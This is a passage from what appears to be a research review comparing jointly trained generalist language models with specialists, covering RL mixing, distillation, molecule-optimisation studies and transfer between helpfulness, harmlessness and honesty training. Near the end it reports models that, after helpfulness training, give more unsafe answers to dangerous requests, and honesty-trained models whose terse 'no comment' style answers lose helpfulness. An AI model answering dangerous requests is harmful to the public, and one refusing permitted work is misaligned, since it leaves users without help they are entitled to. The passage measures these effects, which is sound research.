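The conclusion is reasonable for the distilled model in particular, because its teachers came from the same starting model and probably had few unfamiliar solutions to pass on. But a score based on 32 attempts can hide useful progress. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 32. If its success rate rises to 20%, that chance rises to 99.9%. The success rate has quadrupled, but the score with 32 attempts has risen by only about a quarter. A developer whose users see a single answer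 should care more about the single-attempt success rate.

The same generalists showed no loss in the two untrained abilities that Wu and colleagues tested, factual recall and reasoning over long documents, but *To Mix or To Merge* found a loss in their ability to judge their own reasoning. Each model was shown its reasoning without the final answer and asked whether it was good enough to support a correct answer. Averaged over four tests, the starting model scored 83.3, the merged model 82.3, the distilled model 81.0 and the joint model only 58.1. The joint model scored 27.5 on IFEval, where it had become much worse at recognising when it had followed instructions, even though it now followed them better.

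Formatting could explain some of that drop. The researchers counted a missing or unreadable verdict as a judgement that the reasoning was insufficient. The joint model's answers to IFEval were nearly always right, so frequent failures to state a verdict properly would sharply lower its score. The researchers also used only one wording of the request. Even so, the result is a reason to test a jointly trained model's self-checking before using it to review its own work.

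### When joint training trails

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on mathematics, coding, instruction following and open-ended chat, and also on all four together. The joint model had clearly lower validation scores than the single-domain models in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly lower scores in coding. Lin and colleagues report training curves rather than a table of final scores, so the size of the gap is hard to state precisely.

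Their tests on larger models compare joint training with the starting model instead of with specialists. The results depended heavily on which model they used:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Instructions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before training | 53.1 | 33.1 | 21.0 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, joint training | 56.3 | 26.0 | 20.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, before training | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.3 | 44.7 |
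| Qwen3-8B-Base, joint training | 29.1 | 21.2 | 27.3 | 62.8 |

The smaller base model improved in all four domains. The larger model, which its developer had already post-trained, lost seven points in coding even though a quarter of its prompts were coding problems. This loss is more serious than falling short of a specialist, because a model that had seen too little coding data should still finish somewhere between the starting model and the specialist.

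Lin and colleagues then changed the update rule but kept the four training domains. At each step, their method gives one domain more weight than the others and discourages increases in probabilities that the previous step lowered. The larger model scored 45.3 in coding when trained this way, so the loss under ordinary joint training was avoidable and didn't come from a lack of capacity.

The explanation of the loss is less certain. Some variants of the method collapsed. One that weighted the domains equally scored 6.2 in mathematics on the 8-billion-parameter model, less than half the model's score before training. Coding scores also varied widely between competing methods. A baseline that raised the coding score to 38.6 on the larger model lowered it to 8.8 on the smaller one. When training is this unstable, the result of a single run may depend as much on chance as on the method.

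### One generalist against four smaller specialists

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, obtained the most favourable result for a generalist. They used four kinds of automatically checked puzzle: working out who is lying, finding a short sequence of button presses, transforming strings by rules, and combining numbers to reach a target. They trained a 4-billion-parameter specialist on each kind, then used the four specialists to help train a single 8-billion-parameter model.

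Ordinary distillation would have made the larger model imitate the smaller ones. Their method, on-policy reverse distillation, instead uses the specialists to adjust updates that come from the checker:

1. The larger model writes answers, and the checker rewards the correct ones.
2. At each token, the training code compares the specialist with its own starting model to find the direction in which reinforcement learning changed its predictions.
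3. It takes the part of the larger model's update that lies along this direction and strengthens it by up to half, leaving the rest alone.

Suppose the checker's update is (2, 4) and the specialist's direction is (1, 0). Increasing the first component by half gives (3, 4). An update of (−2, 4) would become (−3, 4), which moves the model further away from the specialist. The method phases in adjustments away from the specialist gradually, because early rewards are less reliable. In both cases the checker's update determines whether the model moves toward or away from the specialist, so the specialist's ability doesn't limit the larger model's.

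The generalist averaged 58.8, compared with 44.7 for the specialists, and scored higher on all four tasks. Ordinary distillation scored 43.1, close to its teachers' average. Joint training without any specialists scored 47.7.

Park and colleagues deliberately made these specialists easy to beat. The specialists were half the size of the generalist, and the versions used came from partway through training and scored below what the generalist could eventually reach by itself. This suits a study of whether a strong model can learn from weak ones. Specialists of the same size as the generalist are more informative for measuring the gap between the two, and the researchers used them in their single-task experiments.

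| Model with 8 billion parameters | Finding liars | Button presses | Strings | Numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task each, ordinary reinforcement learning | 54.2 | 36.2 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 41.8 |
| All four tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.9 | 43.9 | 35.9 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| One task each, reverse distillation | 73.3 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 54.1 | 55.2 |
| All four tasks, reverse distillation | 80.7 | 59.7 | 39.7 | 55.0 | 58.8 |

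The generalist's lead falls from 14.1 points to 3.6 when it is compared with specialists of the same size trained with the same method, and it scores lower than they do on strings. The lead is still interesting because the generalist saw only half as many prompts from each task, but it also had 300 updates while each specialist had 150. The table's scores are averages of results taken five times during training, so they reflect how fast a model learned as well as how well it did at the end.

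### Data, training length and weak specialists

The four studies look less contradictory when joint training is compared with specialists of the same size. The last column gives the joint model's average minus the specialists' average.

| Study | Steps per specialist | Joint steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge*, 4B | 400 | 1,000 | +1.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, 4B | 300 | 800 | −1.6 |
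| Wu and colleagues, 8B | 300 | 800 | +0.8 |
| Lin and colleagues, 4B | Not stated | Not stated | Negative, plotted only |
| Park and colleagues, 8B | 150 | 300 | +5.9 |

The amount of data probably does not explain the disagreement. Lin and colleagues used 7,500 examples per domain in their main experiments, fewer than the other studies did. In theory, pooling helps most when each domain has little data of its own, so the smaller datasets should have made joint training look better. Park and colleagues had 19,800 examples for each task, and their runs ended before completing one pass through them.

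The kind of data is a more plausible cause. Only Lin and colleagues included open-ended chat, which they scored with a reward model. This can give chat more influence than its share of the prompts suggests. If a model solves a mathematics problem on 95% of attempts, all eight answers in a group will be correct about two-thirds of the time, and GRPO produces no update when all the scores in a group are the same. A reward model almost always gives eight answers eight different scores, so nearly every chat prompt produces an update. *Open-MOPD* (2026), a study of how distillation can favour some domains over others, notes more generally that equal sampling doesn't guarantee equal training, because the size of the gradients can vary greatly between tasks. Lin and colleagues' larger model improved most in chat and got worse in coding, which fits this explanation.

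Including chat doesn't always cause problems, though. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) mixed mathematics and chat prompts and scored both with one reward model. Joint training kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in chat. Scoring half the prompts with a verifier and the other half with a reward model gave weaker results on open-ended tests when the verifiable prompts came from the web. The problem may therefore come from combining two kinds of reward rather than from chat itself. Lin and colleagues could test this by repeating their comparison without the chat domain.

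Training length explains part of the disagreement. In a joint run that divides its prompts equally among four domains, the model has trained on only a quarter as much of each domain as a specialist has at the same step, so it will tend to lag on a curve plotted against steps. In Wu and colleagues' runs, the joint model trailed at step 300 and caught up later. The same effect could explain at least some of the gap in Lin and colleagues' curves.

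Too little training probably isn't the whole explanation. In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues went through the data 15 times, for a total of 112,500 prompts per domain, more than four times as many mathematics prompts as Wu and colleagues used in their joint runs. If the 4-billion-parameter comparison ran for a similar time, the joint model had plenty of time to catch up. Too little training also can't explain why the larger model became worse at coding than it was before training.

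Training length may also explain the different results on IFBench. In both *To Mix or To Merge* and the study by Wu and colleagues, the joint model saw about half as many instruction-following prompts as the specialist. It beat the specialist in *To Mix or To Merge* but scored nine points lower in Wu and colleagues' study at 4 billion parameters. *To Mix or To Merge* used twice the learning rate and more steps, so both of its models may have reached the point where further prompts added little. At that point, a joint model can catch up with a specialist using far less data.

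Weak specialists explain most of the lead that Park and colleagues report, and probably some of the leads in mathematics elsewhere. The similar-budget experiment in *To Mix or To Merge* shows how sensitive the comparison is to how long the specialists train. Models combined from specialists trained for 200 steps averaged 57.0, while those combined by the better methods from specialists trained for 400 steps averaged about 61. That gain is about four times the one-point difference between the joint model and the specialists. Longer runs would be needed to tell whether the specialists would have overtaken the joint model.

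A better test would train every specialist until its score stops rising and keep its best version. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), an experiment with mathematics, coding, question answering and creative writing, does this at each stage of its training. The joint model should then continue training until it has used as many prompts from each domain as that domain's specialist, with its scores recorded along the way. The intermediate scores would show how much performance a developer loses by stopping early to save compute, and the final scores would show whether any gap remains when both kinds of model have had enough training.

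## Experiments that leave targets out of training

A developer can't train for every request users will make, so a generalist's value depends partly on how it handles targets it wasn't trained on. The most explicit tests are in molecule design, where software can estimate a molecule's properties as numbers and researchers can state exactly which combinations of properties they kept out of training.

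### Editing molecules to order

Drug designers often start with a promising molecule and change it to improve several properties at once. Dey and colleagues made this a task for language models. The prompt contains a list of properties to raise or lower and a molecule in SMILES, a notation for writing atoms and bonds as a line of text. The model outputs the SMILES of an edited molecule. The study uses six properties: passage into the brain, binding to a dopamine receptor, fat solubility, absorption from the gut, the risk of causing mutations, and a general drug-likeness score.

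The training examples came from about 255,000 pairs of similar molecules that differed in one fragment. For each combination of properties, the researchers kept the pairs in which one molecule beat the other on every property by a set margin, such as 0.1 for drug-likeness or 0.2 for passage into the brain. The model then learned to write the better molecule when given the worse one. Because this is supervised training, in which the model's own answers are not scored, the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

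For each combination, the researchers tested the models on up to 500 molecules from a separate database, and each model proposed 20 edits per molecule. The success rate is the share of test molecules for which at least one edit improved every requested property. Software estimated all the properties, and no laboratory measurements confirm the improvements.

This measure is generous, because 20 edits that each had an independent 10% chance of success would give a success rate of 88%. It also doesn't measure how much of the original molecule survives, although preserving its core is part of the task. The researchers report this separately as Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number found in either. Every training pair had a similarity above 0.6. For most of the trained models, successful edits averaged between 0.4 and 0.6, so many of them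 changed the molecule more than any training example did.

### Combinations that the generalist trained on

The best generalist beat the best specialist on three of the five trained combinations. Its largest win was on the four-property combination with few training pairs, by 57.4% to 30.0%. It lost slightly on two combinations with plenty of data, by 83.0% to 86.8% and by 85.8% to 90.0%.

These figures use the highest test score among up to six generalists, but a developer would usually deploy only one. The next table compares the broadest generalist, which trained on combinations of all six properties, with the specialist built on the same starting model, either Mistral-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. Scores are success rates in per cent.

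| Properties to improve | Training pairs | Mistral specialist | Mistral generalist | Llama specialist | Llama generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, dopamine, fat solubility | 2,064 | 84.8 | 83.0 | 86.8 | 77.0 |
| Brain, dopamine, drug-likeness | 4,472 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 90.0 | 79.6 |
| Brain, fat solubility, drug-likeness | 4,048 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Dopamine, fat solubility, drug-likeness | 2,114 | 62.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 57.0 |
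| All four | 624 | 30.0 | 54.0 | 28.0 | 52.2 |

With either starting model, the broadest generalist wins two of the five comparisons. The Mistral generalist loses the other three by two points or less, and with 500 test molecules, chance could explain differences that small. The Llama generalist trails by about ten points on the first two combinations, which is too much for chance to explain.

The generalist's 24-point lead on the four-property combination is large for both starting models. It fits the argument that pooling data helps most when a target has few examples of its own. But this combination is also the only trained one in the table with four properties, so its difficulty could explain some of the lead. Training a three-property specialist on only 624 of its pairs would show how much of the lead comes from scarce data.

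The amount of data doesn't explain the other results, because the second and third combinations have similar numbers of pairs, yet specialists do better on one and generalists on the other. Dey and colleagues suggest that binding to one receptor is a more specialised goal than fat solubility or drug-likeness. Binding also correlates with passage into the brain (0.6), and they think a specialist trained on both can learn more targeted edits.

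The specialists may also have outperformed the generalist by making larger changes. On the second combination, the Llama specialist's successful edits averaged a similarity of 0.46 to the original molecule, and the generalist's averaged 0.56. A model that changes more of a molecule has more ways to improve it. If success also required a similarity above 0.6, the generalist might do better than the specialists.

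### The missing specialist on unseen combinations

Dey and colleagues kept five combinations out of the generalists' training. The last column of the table gives the best result from a model they had not trained to edit molecules. That model was either LlaSMol, a chemistry model, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Unseen combination | Pairs available | Mistral generalist | Llama generalist | Best other model |
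|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation risk, fat solubility, drug-likeness | 3,132 | 95.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 |
| Brain, dopamine, mutation risk, drug-likeness | 601 | 79.0 | 74.2 | 30.4 |
| Brain, gut, mutation risk, drug-likeness | 191 | 86.4 | 93.2 | 53.4 |
| Brain, mutation risk, fat solubility, drug-likeness | 373 | 91.1 | 95.3 | 64.9 |
| Gut, mutation risk, fat solubility, drug-likeness | 234 | 91.7 | 97.9 | 65.6 |

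The generalists succeed on 74% to 98% of molecules and clearly beat the models without this training. The comparison includes no specialists, so it doesn't measure the gap between them and the generalists. Specialists could have been trained, because the dataset includes training pairs for all five combinations. Dey and colleagues write that specialists are not applicable here because the combinations are absent from the training data, but they are absent only from the generalists' training data. A specialist took up to an hour to train on one GPU, so training the five missing specialists from both starting models would have taken about ten GPU hours, compared with about 120 for the project.

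A success rate of 95% is hard to interpret without those specialists. If a specialist scored 99%, the generalist would have lost a little by never seeing the combination, but if it scored 85%, related data would have helped the generalist more than direct training helped the specialist. The second outcome seems likely for the four combinations with about 600 pairs or fewer, because the generalist clearly beat the specialist on the trained combination with 624 pairs. The first combination in the table, with 3,132 pairs, would be a harder test.

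Raw success rates can be misleading when compared across tasks of different difficulty. The Mistral specialist trained on four properties succeeded on 30.0% of molecules when asked to improve all four. When asked to improve only three of them, it succeeded on between 54.0% and 90.2%, even though it had never trained on those shorter requests, because improving three properties is easier than improving four.

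A second useful control would be a generalist trained on every combination, including the five held out. Comparing the two generalists would show how much performance on a combination drops when it is left out of training, whereas the specialist would show how the generalist compares with a model devoted to the target.

The held-out combinations are also only partly new, because every individual property occurs in the training data. The dataset covers all 63 possible combinations of six properties, and the researchers held out five. The generalist therefore trained on most of the combinations similar to each held-out one.

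Some of the same edits may have appeared in training. Any pair that improves passage into the brain, mutation risk, fat solubility and drug-likeness also qualifies as an example for the trained combination that omits mutation risk, and the selection rule doesn't exclude such pairs. The test therefore shows that the generalist can respond to a new list of familiar properties, but it is weaker evidence about whether the generalist can find kinds of edit it has never seen.

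### Ten properties with target levels

*Large Language Models for Controllable Multi-property Multi-objective Molecule Optimization*, from the same research group, makes the task more realistic. It uses ten properties, including risks to the heart and liver, and the prompt gives a target level for each property that needs to improve. An edit succeeds if it improves every poor property and keeps every good one within a set margin of its starting value.

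The best generalist beat the best specialist on four of the five trained combinations. The table also shows how the breadth of training matters. The "related" generalists trained only on the combination's properties, together and in smaller sets, while the "broad" generalists trained on sets drawn from all ten properties.

| Properties | Mistral specialist | Mistral related | Mistral broad | Llama specialist | Llama related | Llama broad |
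|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, fat solubility, drug-likeness | 71.0 | 84.8 | 89.4 | 84.2 | 88.8 | 79.4 |
| Heart, liver, drug-likeness | 81.8 | 83.2 | 88.4 | 85.4 | 90.8 | 79.0 |
| Membranes, cancer, heart, fat solubility | 85.6 | 86.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| Brain, dopamine, fat solubility, drug-likeness | 56.6 | 50.6 | 48.4 | 43.6 | 51.0 | 42.6 |
| Dopamine, gut, mutation risk, drug-likeness | 44.6 | 53.4 | 52.2 | 35.4 | 50.4 | 41.8 |

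The related generalists beat the specialist from the same starting model in nine of ten comparisons, while the broad generalists did so in only four. Closely related examples apparently helped a good deal, but adding the other properties often cancelled the benefit.

The researchers suggest that conflicting objectives weakened the broad model on the combination where the Mistral specialist did best. The short training run may also be a reason. The broad generalists trained for 1,800 steps of 128 examples, about 230,000 in total, from a collection of up to a million pairs. They saw less than a quarter of the data, whereas the specialists went through theirs ten times and the related generalists five times. A longer run would show whether the broad models still fall behind.

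The usual success rate can include edits that do not reach a useful level. A stricter measure requires every improved property to pass a threshold that the researchers call pharmaceutically relevant, although they set it at the 60th percentile of their training molecules. On this measure, the best generalist's success rate falls from 89.4% to 32.6% on the first combination and from 53.4% to 9.0% on the last. The generalists still win on the same four combinations, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Most edits counted as successes for either kind of model would therefore need further work.

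The study also held out five combinations from training. It again included no specialists for comparison, although the dataset has between 516 and 1,800 pairs for each combination. The broad Mistral generalist averaged 62.9% on these combinations and 70.6% on the trained ones. Most of that difference seems to come from dopamine binding. The model scored at least 74.6% on all six combinations without this property, trained or not, and at most 52.2% on the four that included it. Among the combinations without dopamine binding, it averaged 84.1% on trained ones and 81.8% on unseen ones.

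With dopamine binding, the averages were 50.3% and 34.5%, a much larger drop. Both unseen combinations in this group also include lowering the risk to the heart, but many drugs that bind to the dopamine receptor also block a potassium channel that the heart needs. The drop may reflect this conflict more than the missing training. A specialist for each combination would help separate these two explanations, because it would face the same conflict but would have been trained on that combination.

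### One new wording, opposite results

New wording hurt the generalists in the first study and some of the specialists in the second, so the two studies reached opposite conclusions about it. In the second study, only the Mistral generalist was consistent, with scores that moved by less than four points, although the study describes its generalists as consistent.

The Llama generalist scored 10 to 16 points higher when the wording was new. On the first combination, its success rate rose from 79.4% to 95.6%. Although these are improvements, their size shows that the model is still sensitive to wording.

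Part of the reason may be that the familiar wording led the Llama generalist to write invalid SMILES, which describe no possible molecule. Depending on the combination, all 20 of its answers were invalid for 6% to 17% of test molecules. The figure was 11% on the first combination, so the model could not have reached a 95.6% success rate there without giving valid answers for more molecules.

This problem changes the comparison with specialists. The broad Llama generalist beat the Llama specialist on one of five combinations with the familiar wording, but on four when both received the new wording. A developer who saw only one of these results would misjudge how reliable the difference is.

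The second study's generalists may have handled new wording better because their training prompts were more varied. Both studies trained with five versions of the general instruction, but the first always listed the requested changes in the same format, while the second phrased each change in five ways. However, each study tested only one new instruction and one new name for each property. Testing ten new wordings would show whether either result is typical.

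### New properties and a new protein

A model that handles new combinations of properties may still fail when a single property is new. *Deciphering Scientific Reasoning Steps from Outcome Data for Molecule Optimization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the GeLLM³O models, from the first of these two studies, did worse on properties outside their training. The newer system, DESRO, is meant to avoid this by learning the reasons for each edit as well as the result.

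To make the training data, the researchers grouped molecules that share a fragment and compared the measured properties of each group. OpenAI's o1-mini then wrote rules that might explain the differences, such as the effect of adding a fluorine atom. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 197,000 of these explanations, each leading to an edited molecule.

On five unseen combinations, DESRO clearly beat the other models on four and roughly matched the best on the fifth. It did best on the four-property combinations, though it had never trained on more than three properties at once. This is a harder test than the one for GeLLM³O, whose training included larger combinations. But the five baselines were general models, chemistry models and earlier molecule editors, so this comparison also lacks specialists trained on the unseen combinations.

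Liu and colleagues then tested the models on a protein that was absent from training, ClpP2 from the tuberculosis bacterium. The task was to edit a molecule so that it would bind better to ClpP2. All of DESRO's edits improved the estimated binding, while the other models had little success. The test used a single starting molecule, and the estimate came from docking software, which predicts how well a molecule fits a protein. The result is encouraging, but it gives little indication of how often the method would work for other molecules or proteins.

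The researchers also tested three properties that were new to the model: oral bioavailability, toxicity in clinical trials, and the sensitivity of a cancer cell line to a drug. They report that DESRO could improve molecules for these too. The prompt included an expert's analysis of the property, which supplied some of the knowledge that a specialist model would get from training. That is a sensible way to use such a model, but it means the test measures how well the model applies a description, which is easier than working out for itself what affects the property.

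### New objectives described in words

The equivalent test for ordinary text is whether a model can satisfy an objective it was never trained for. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made an early attempt, using a separate model of the same name that rewrites another model's answers. Its training data contain pairs of answers, with a judgement of which is better on each objective. The prompt contains the worse answer and describes the objectives on which the other is better, and MetaAligner learns to write the better one. Because the list of objectives changes from one example to the next, training encourages the model to use it, and a user can later add a description of a new objective.

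The researchers trained MetaAligner on instruction following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. They then added six new objectives to the prompt one at a time: specificity, factuality, readability, fairness, repetition and length. It rewrote a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model's answers to 2,700 prompts, and GPT-4 compared the results with reference answers. With the 7-billion-parameter MetaAligner, the share of comparisons won rose by 25.2 percentage points for specificity, 17.5 for readability and 14.5 for factuality.

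The win rate on an objective jumped when its description was added to the prompt and then stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the model used the descriptions. The smallest version, with 1.1 billion parameters, improved little on most of the new objectives, while the 7-billion and 13-billion versions reached average win rates of 48.5% and 61.3%. New requests could also conflict with earlier ones, as when asking for fairness lowered the scores for readability and factuality.

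Some of the new objectives are closely related to the old ones. Factuality is hard to separate from truthfulness, and a more helpful answer is often more specific. The MAESTRO experiment also changed only half of the target, replacing harmlessness with humour but keeping helpfulness.

Another comparison in the same paper suggests how much general improvement can raise scores. The researchers trained a rewriting specialist of the same size on instruction following alone and tested it on all four objectives. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against the reference answers. The figures for the original answers, which came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, are MetaAligner's final scores minus its reported gains.

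| Objective | Original answers | Instruction-following specialist | MetaAligner, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 16.7 | 52.4 | 51.3 |
| Honesty | 12.0 | 44.2 | 48.0 |
| Truthfulness | 18.7 | 37.2 | 55.7 |
| Helpfulness | 16.3 | 39.1 | 44.3 |

The specialist leads by only one point on its own target. On the three objectives it never trained on, it still achieves between half and nine-tenths of MetaAligner's gain. Rewriting an answer to follow instructions better evidently makes it look better to GPT-4 in other ways too. A rise on an unseen objective is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood something new, unless general improvement would not help with that objective.

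Yang and colleagues did not train a specialist on any of the six new objectives. They note that win rates were generally higher on the trained objectives than on the new ones, but that gap could come from differences in difficulty, as it did with the molecules. A specialist for readability would show how much MetaAligner loses by working from a description alone. Asking the original model to revise its own answer for readability would be another useful baseline. The researchers tried self-revision only on the trained objectives, where the 70-billion-parameter model averaged about nine points lower than MetaAligner. MetaAligner's lead may be smaller with current models.

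### How much specialists lose on other tasks

New tasks are further from the training data than new combinations or new descriptions. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how specialists change at increasing distances from their training. They started from Qwen3-8B and made specialists in chemistry, physics, and translation between English and eight languages with little training data. The training examples contained questions and final answers but no reasoning.

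The researchers tested each specialist on its own task, on other tasks in the same field or languages, and on five tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding. They also compared full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, with layer-selective tuning, which changes only the bottom four and top sixteen layers.

| Model | Own task | Related tasks | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry: starting model | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 |
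| Chemistry: full fine-tuning | 59.7 | 57.7 | 33.6 |
| Chemistry: selected layers | 29.6 | 60.2 | 44.0 |
| Physics: starting model | 90.2 | 68.6 | 42.2 |
| Physics: full fine-tuning | 90.7 | 68.4 | 16.3 |
| Physics: selected layers | 93.7 | 70.1 | 38.5 |
| Translation: starting model | 29.5 | 45.0 | 42.2 |
| Translation: full fine-tuning | 35.9 | 23.9 | 6.9 |
| Translation: selected layers | 35.7 | 44.0 | 39.1 |

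In physics, full fine-tuning gained half a point on the trained task and lost 26 points on unrelated ones. In translation, full fine-tuning and selected-layer tuning both improved the trained task by about six points, but full fine-tuning lost 35 points on unrelated tasks and selected-layer tuning lost three. A model can therefore specialize without large losses on unrelated tasks. Chemistry did show a trade-off, because full fine-tuning gained four times as much as selected-layer tuning on the trained task but also lost more on unrelated ones.

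Much of this trade-off seems to depend on how far the model drifts from its starting point. When Tu and colleagues added a drift penalty to full fine-tuning and raised its coefficient from 0.05 to 0.5, the chemistry specialist's score on its own task fell from 39.4 to 22.4, while its score on unrelated tasks rose from 30.0 to 36.1. A comparison of a specialist and a generalist on new tasks could therefore favour whichever model had the stronger penalty, so researchers should report how far each one drifted.

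Some of the losses may come from the specialists reasoning less often rather than from lost knowledge. The fully fine-tuned chemistry specialist wrote a complete block of reasoning for only 8.9% of its answers to chemistry questions, compared with 87.9% for the starting model and 92.5% for the specialist with selected layers. A model trained to give bare answers may also stop reasoning about mathematics problems that it could otherwise solve. Making the specialists reason before answering the unrelated tests would help separate the two causes.

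The study has no generalist trained jointly on chemistry, physics and translation, so it can't show whether mixed training would have preserved more. Tu and colleagues also distilled each specialist by having it write out its reasoning, filtering the answers for quality, and training a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on what remained. The students largely took on their teachers' strengths and weaknesses. On unrelated tasks, the student of the fully fine-tuned translation specialist scored 15.1, and the student of the one trained only in selected layers scored 41.2.

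Across 27 scores, the rank correlation between teachers and students was 0.96. Some of that correlation arises because some tests are easier for every model, but a permutation test that kept the three domains separate also supported the link (p = 0.009). Filtering a specialist's answers on its own task evidently doesn't remove whatever causes the losses on other tasks. A developer who plans to distil several specialists into a generalist should therefore first test the specialists on unrelated tasks.

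## Experiments on how training one safety-related behaviour changes others

Ordinary tests of mathematics and coding showed that Tu and colleagues' specialist models for chemistry, physics and translation had got worse at tasks outside their training. Those tests would not show whether a specialist had become less honest or more willing to help with something dangerous. Other experiments look for such changes by training a model on one safety-related behaviour, or on a narrow task that seems unrelated to safety, and then measuring its other behaviours.

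### Reading a table of trained and tested behaviours

The researchers score the starting model on every behaviour, train a separate copy on each one, and score every copy on all of them. Subtracting the starting model's scores from each copy's scores gives a table of transfer. Each row shows the effects of one kind of training, and each column shows how each kind of training changed one behaviour. The numbers below are invented, and a positive number is an improvement.

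| Trained on | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +20 | −4 | +3 |
| Harmlessness | +6 | +15 | +2 |
| Honesty | +7 | +1 | +12 |
| Neutral conversations | +9 | −3 | +1 |

The last row is a control, a copy of the model trained on conversations unrelated to any of the three behaviours. Its helpfulness rose by nine points, compared with six for the copy trained on harmlessness. Both gains may come simply from being trained to write complete answers. Relative to the control, harmlessness training lowered helpfulness by three points. Helpfulness training lowered harmlessness by four points, but harmlessness also fell by three in the control, so that much of the drop probably comes from fine-tuning in general. The control is only useful if its data match the other datasets in size, length and format.

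Large tables also produce false alarms. A table of ten behaviours has 90 off-diagonal entries. Even if none of the effects were real, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag four or five entries on average, so surprising entries should be checked with repeated training runs.

The column labels can also mislead. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) show in *Position* that researchers use "honesty" to mean giving accurate information, admitting ignorance, or staying objective instead of flattering the user. A model that learns to say "I don't know" more often becomes more honest in the second sense, but may score lower on a test that rewards informative answers. Two studies could therefore report opposite effects on honesty and both be correct, because they tested different senses of the word.

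### Training for three properties separately

In *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025) trained separate modules for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and tested each resulting model on all three. Their system, TrinityX, keeps the three modules as experts inside one model, and a router sets how much each expert contributes based on the input.

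The helpfulness data were 20,000 instructions with answers, the harmlessness data were 27,186 safe question-and-answer pairs, and the honesty data were half of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Helpfulness is the percentage of comparisons won, as judged by GPT-4o. Harmlessness is the percentage of answers that a moderation model classed as unsafe, so lower is better. Honesty is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

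The paper also lists scores for H³Fusion, a 2024 system by Tekin and colleagues. Both sets of results in the table use LLaMA-2-7B.

| Trained on | H³Fusion: helpful | H³Fusion: unsafe | H³Fusion: honest | TrinityX: helpful | TrinityX: unsafe | TrinityX: honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 13.8 | 42.0 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 41.0 | 40.7 |
| Helpfulness | 66.5 | 46.0 | 26.9 | 89.0 | 33.3 | 40.7 |
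| Harmlessness | 59.9 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 81.5 | 23.1 | 80.2 |
| Honesty | 6.8 | 3.2 | 41.1 | 85.5 | 2.1 | 63.0 |
| All three, combined | 80.0 | 28.8 | 41.7 | 96.8 | 30.0 | 98.7 |

The H³Fusion results contain two clear cases of negative transfer. Helpfulness training raised the share of unsafe answers by four points, presumably because the model also became more helpful with dangerous requests. Honesty training almost eliminated unsafe answers but halved the already low win rate. Very short answers, or refusals to comment, would produce this pattern because they are rarely unsafe or false but seldom win a comparison.

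In TrinityX, honesty training instead raised the win rate by 49 points. Kashyap and colleagues attribute the contrast with H³Fusion to fewer invented facts. That may be part of the reason, but helpfulness training raised the win rate by 52 points and harmlessness training by 45, so the content of the data made little difference. LLaMA-2-7B is a base model with no training in following instructions, so almost any set of questions with good answers should help it win comparisons. The comparison has no neutral control to show how much of the rise is transfer between the three properties.

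Specialist models were often not the best at the property they were trained for. The honesty model gave far fewer unsafe answers than the harmlessness model, and the harmlessness model scored 17 points higher on honesty than the honesty model did. With three other starting models (Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and DeepSeek-7B), honesty training gave the best result of the three kinds of training on every measure. This is surprising because the honesty dataset was the smallest, with 5,678 examples after expansion. The result may come from learning to avoid falsehoods, or from a feature of the data unrelated to honesty.

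*When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports similar results for a follow-up system, AlignX. The LLaMA model trained on harmlessness gave unsafe answers 23.3% of the time, the one trained on honesty 6.2%, and the combined model 29.4%. The two studies share their authors, datasets and measures, so the second adds little independent support.

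### What the composite score hides

Both papers summarise each model with one number:

(helpfulness + honesty − unsafe answers) ÷ 3

On this measure the combined TrinityX model beats every single-property model. With LLaMA-2-7B it scores 55.1, compared with about 48.8 for the honesty model, which comes second. The combined model scores higher even though it gives unsafe answers 30.0% of the time and the honesty model 2.1%, because its gains of 11 points in helpfulness and 36 in honesty outweigh its loss of 28 points in safety. Its rate of unsafe answers is also seven points higher than the harmlessness specialist's, a recovery rate of 61% on that property.

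This loss relative to the specialists occurred only with LLaMA-2-7B. With the other three starting models, the combined version gave fewer unsafe answers than any specialist.

Another loss occurs with all four, but the composite does not show it. Both papers also include tests of a version with the experts and the router but without the separate fine-tuning stage. The next table shows the effect of adding that stage. The composites are calculated from the three published scores.

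| Starting model | TrinityX: unsafe | TrinityX: composite | AlignX: unsafe | AlignX: composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 22.9 → 30.0 | 48.8 → 55.1 | 24.7 → 29.4 | 43.1 → 51.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.5 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 49.8 | 25.1 → 28.9 | 41.7 → 49.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.3 → 32.4 | 44.9 → 47.2 | 25.8 → 30.1 | 39.8 → 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 23.2 → 30.9 | 47.5 → 50.2 | 23.2 → 28.0 | 47.6 → 54.1 |

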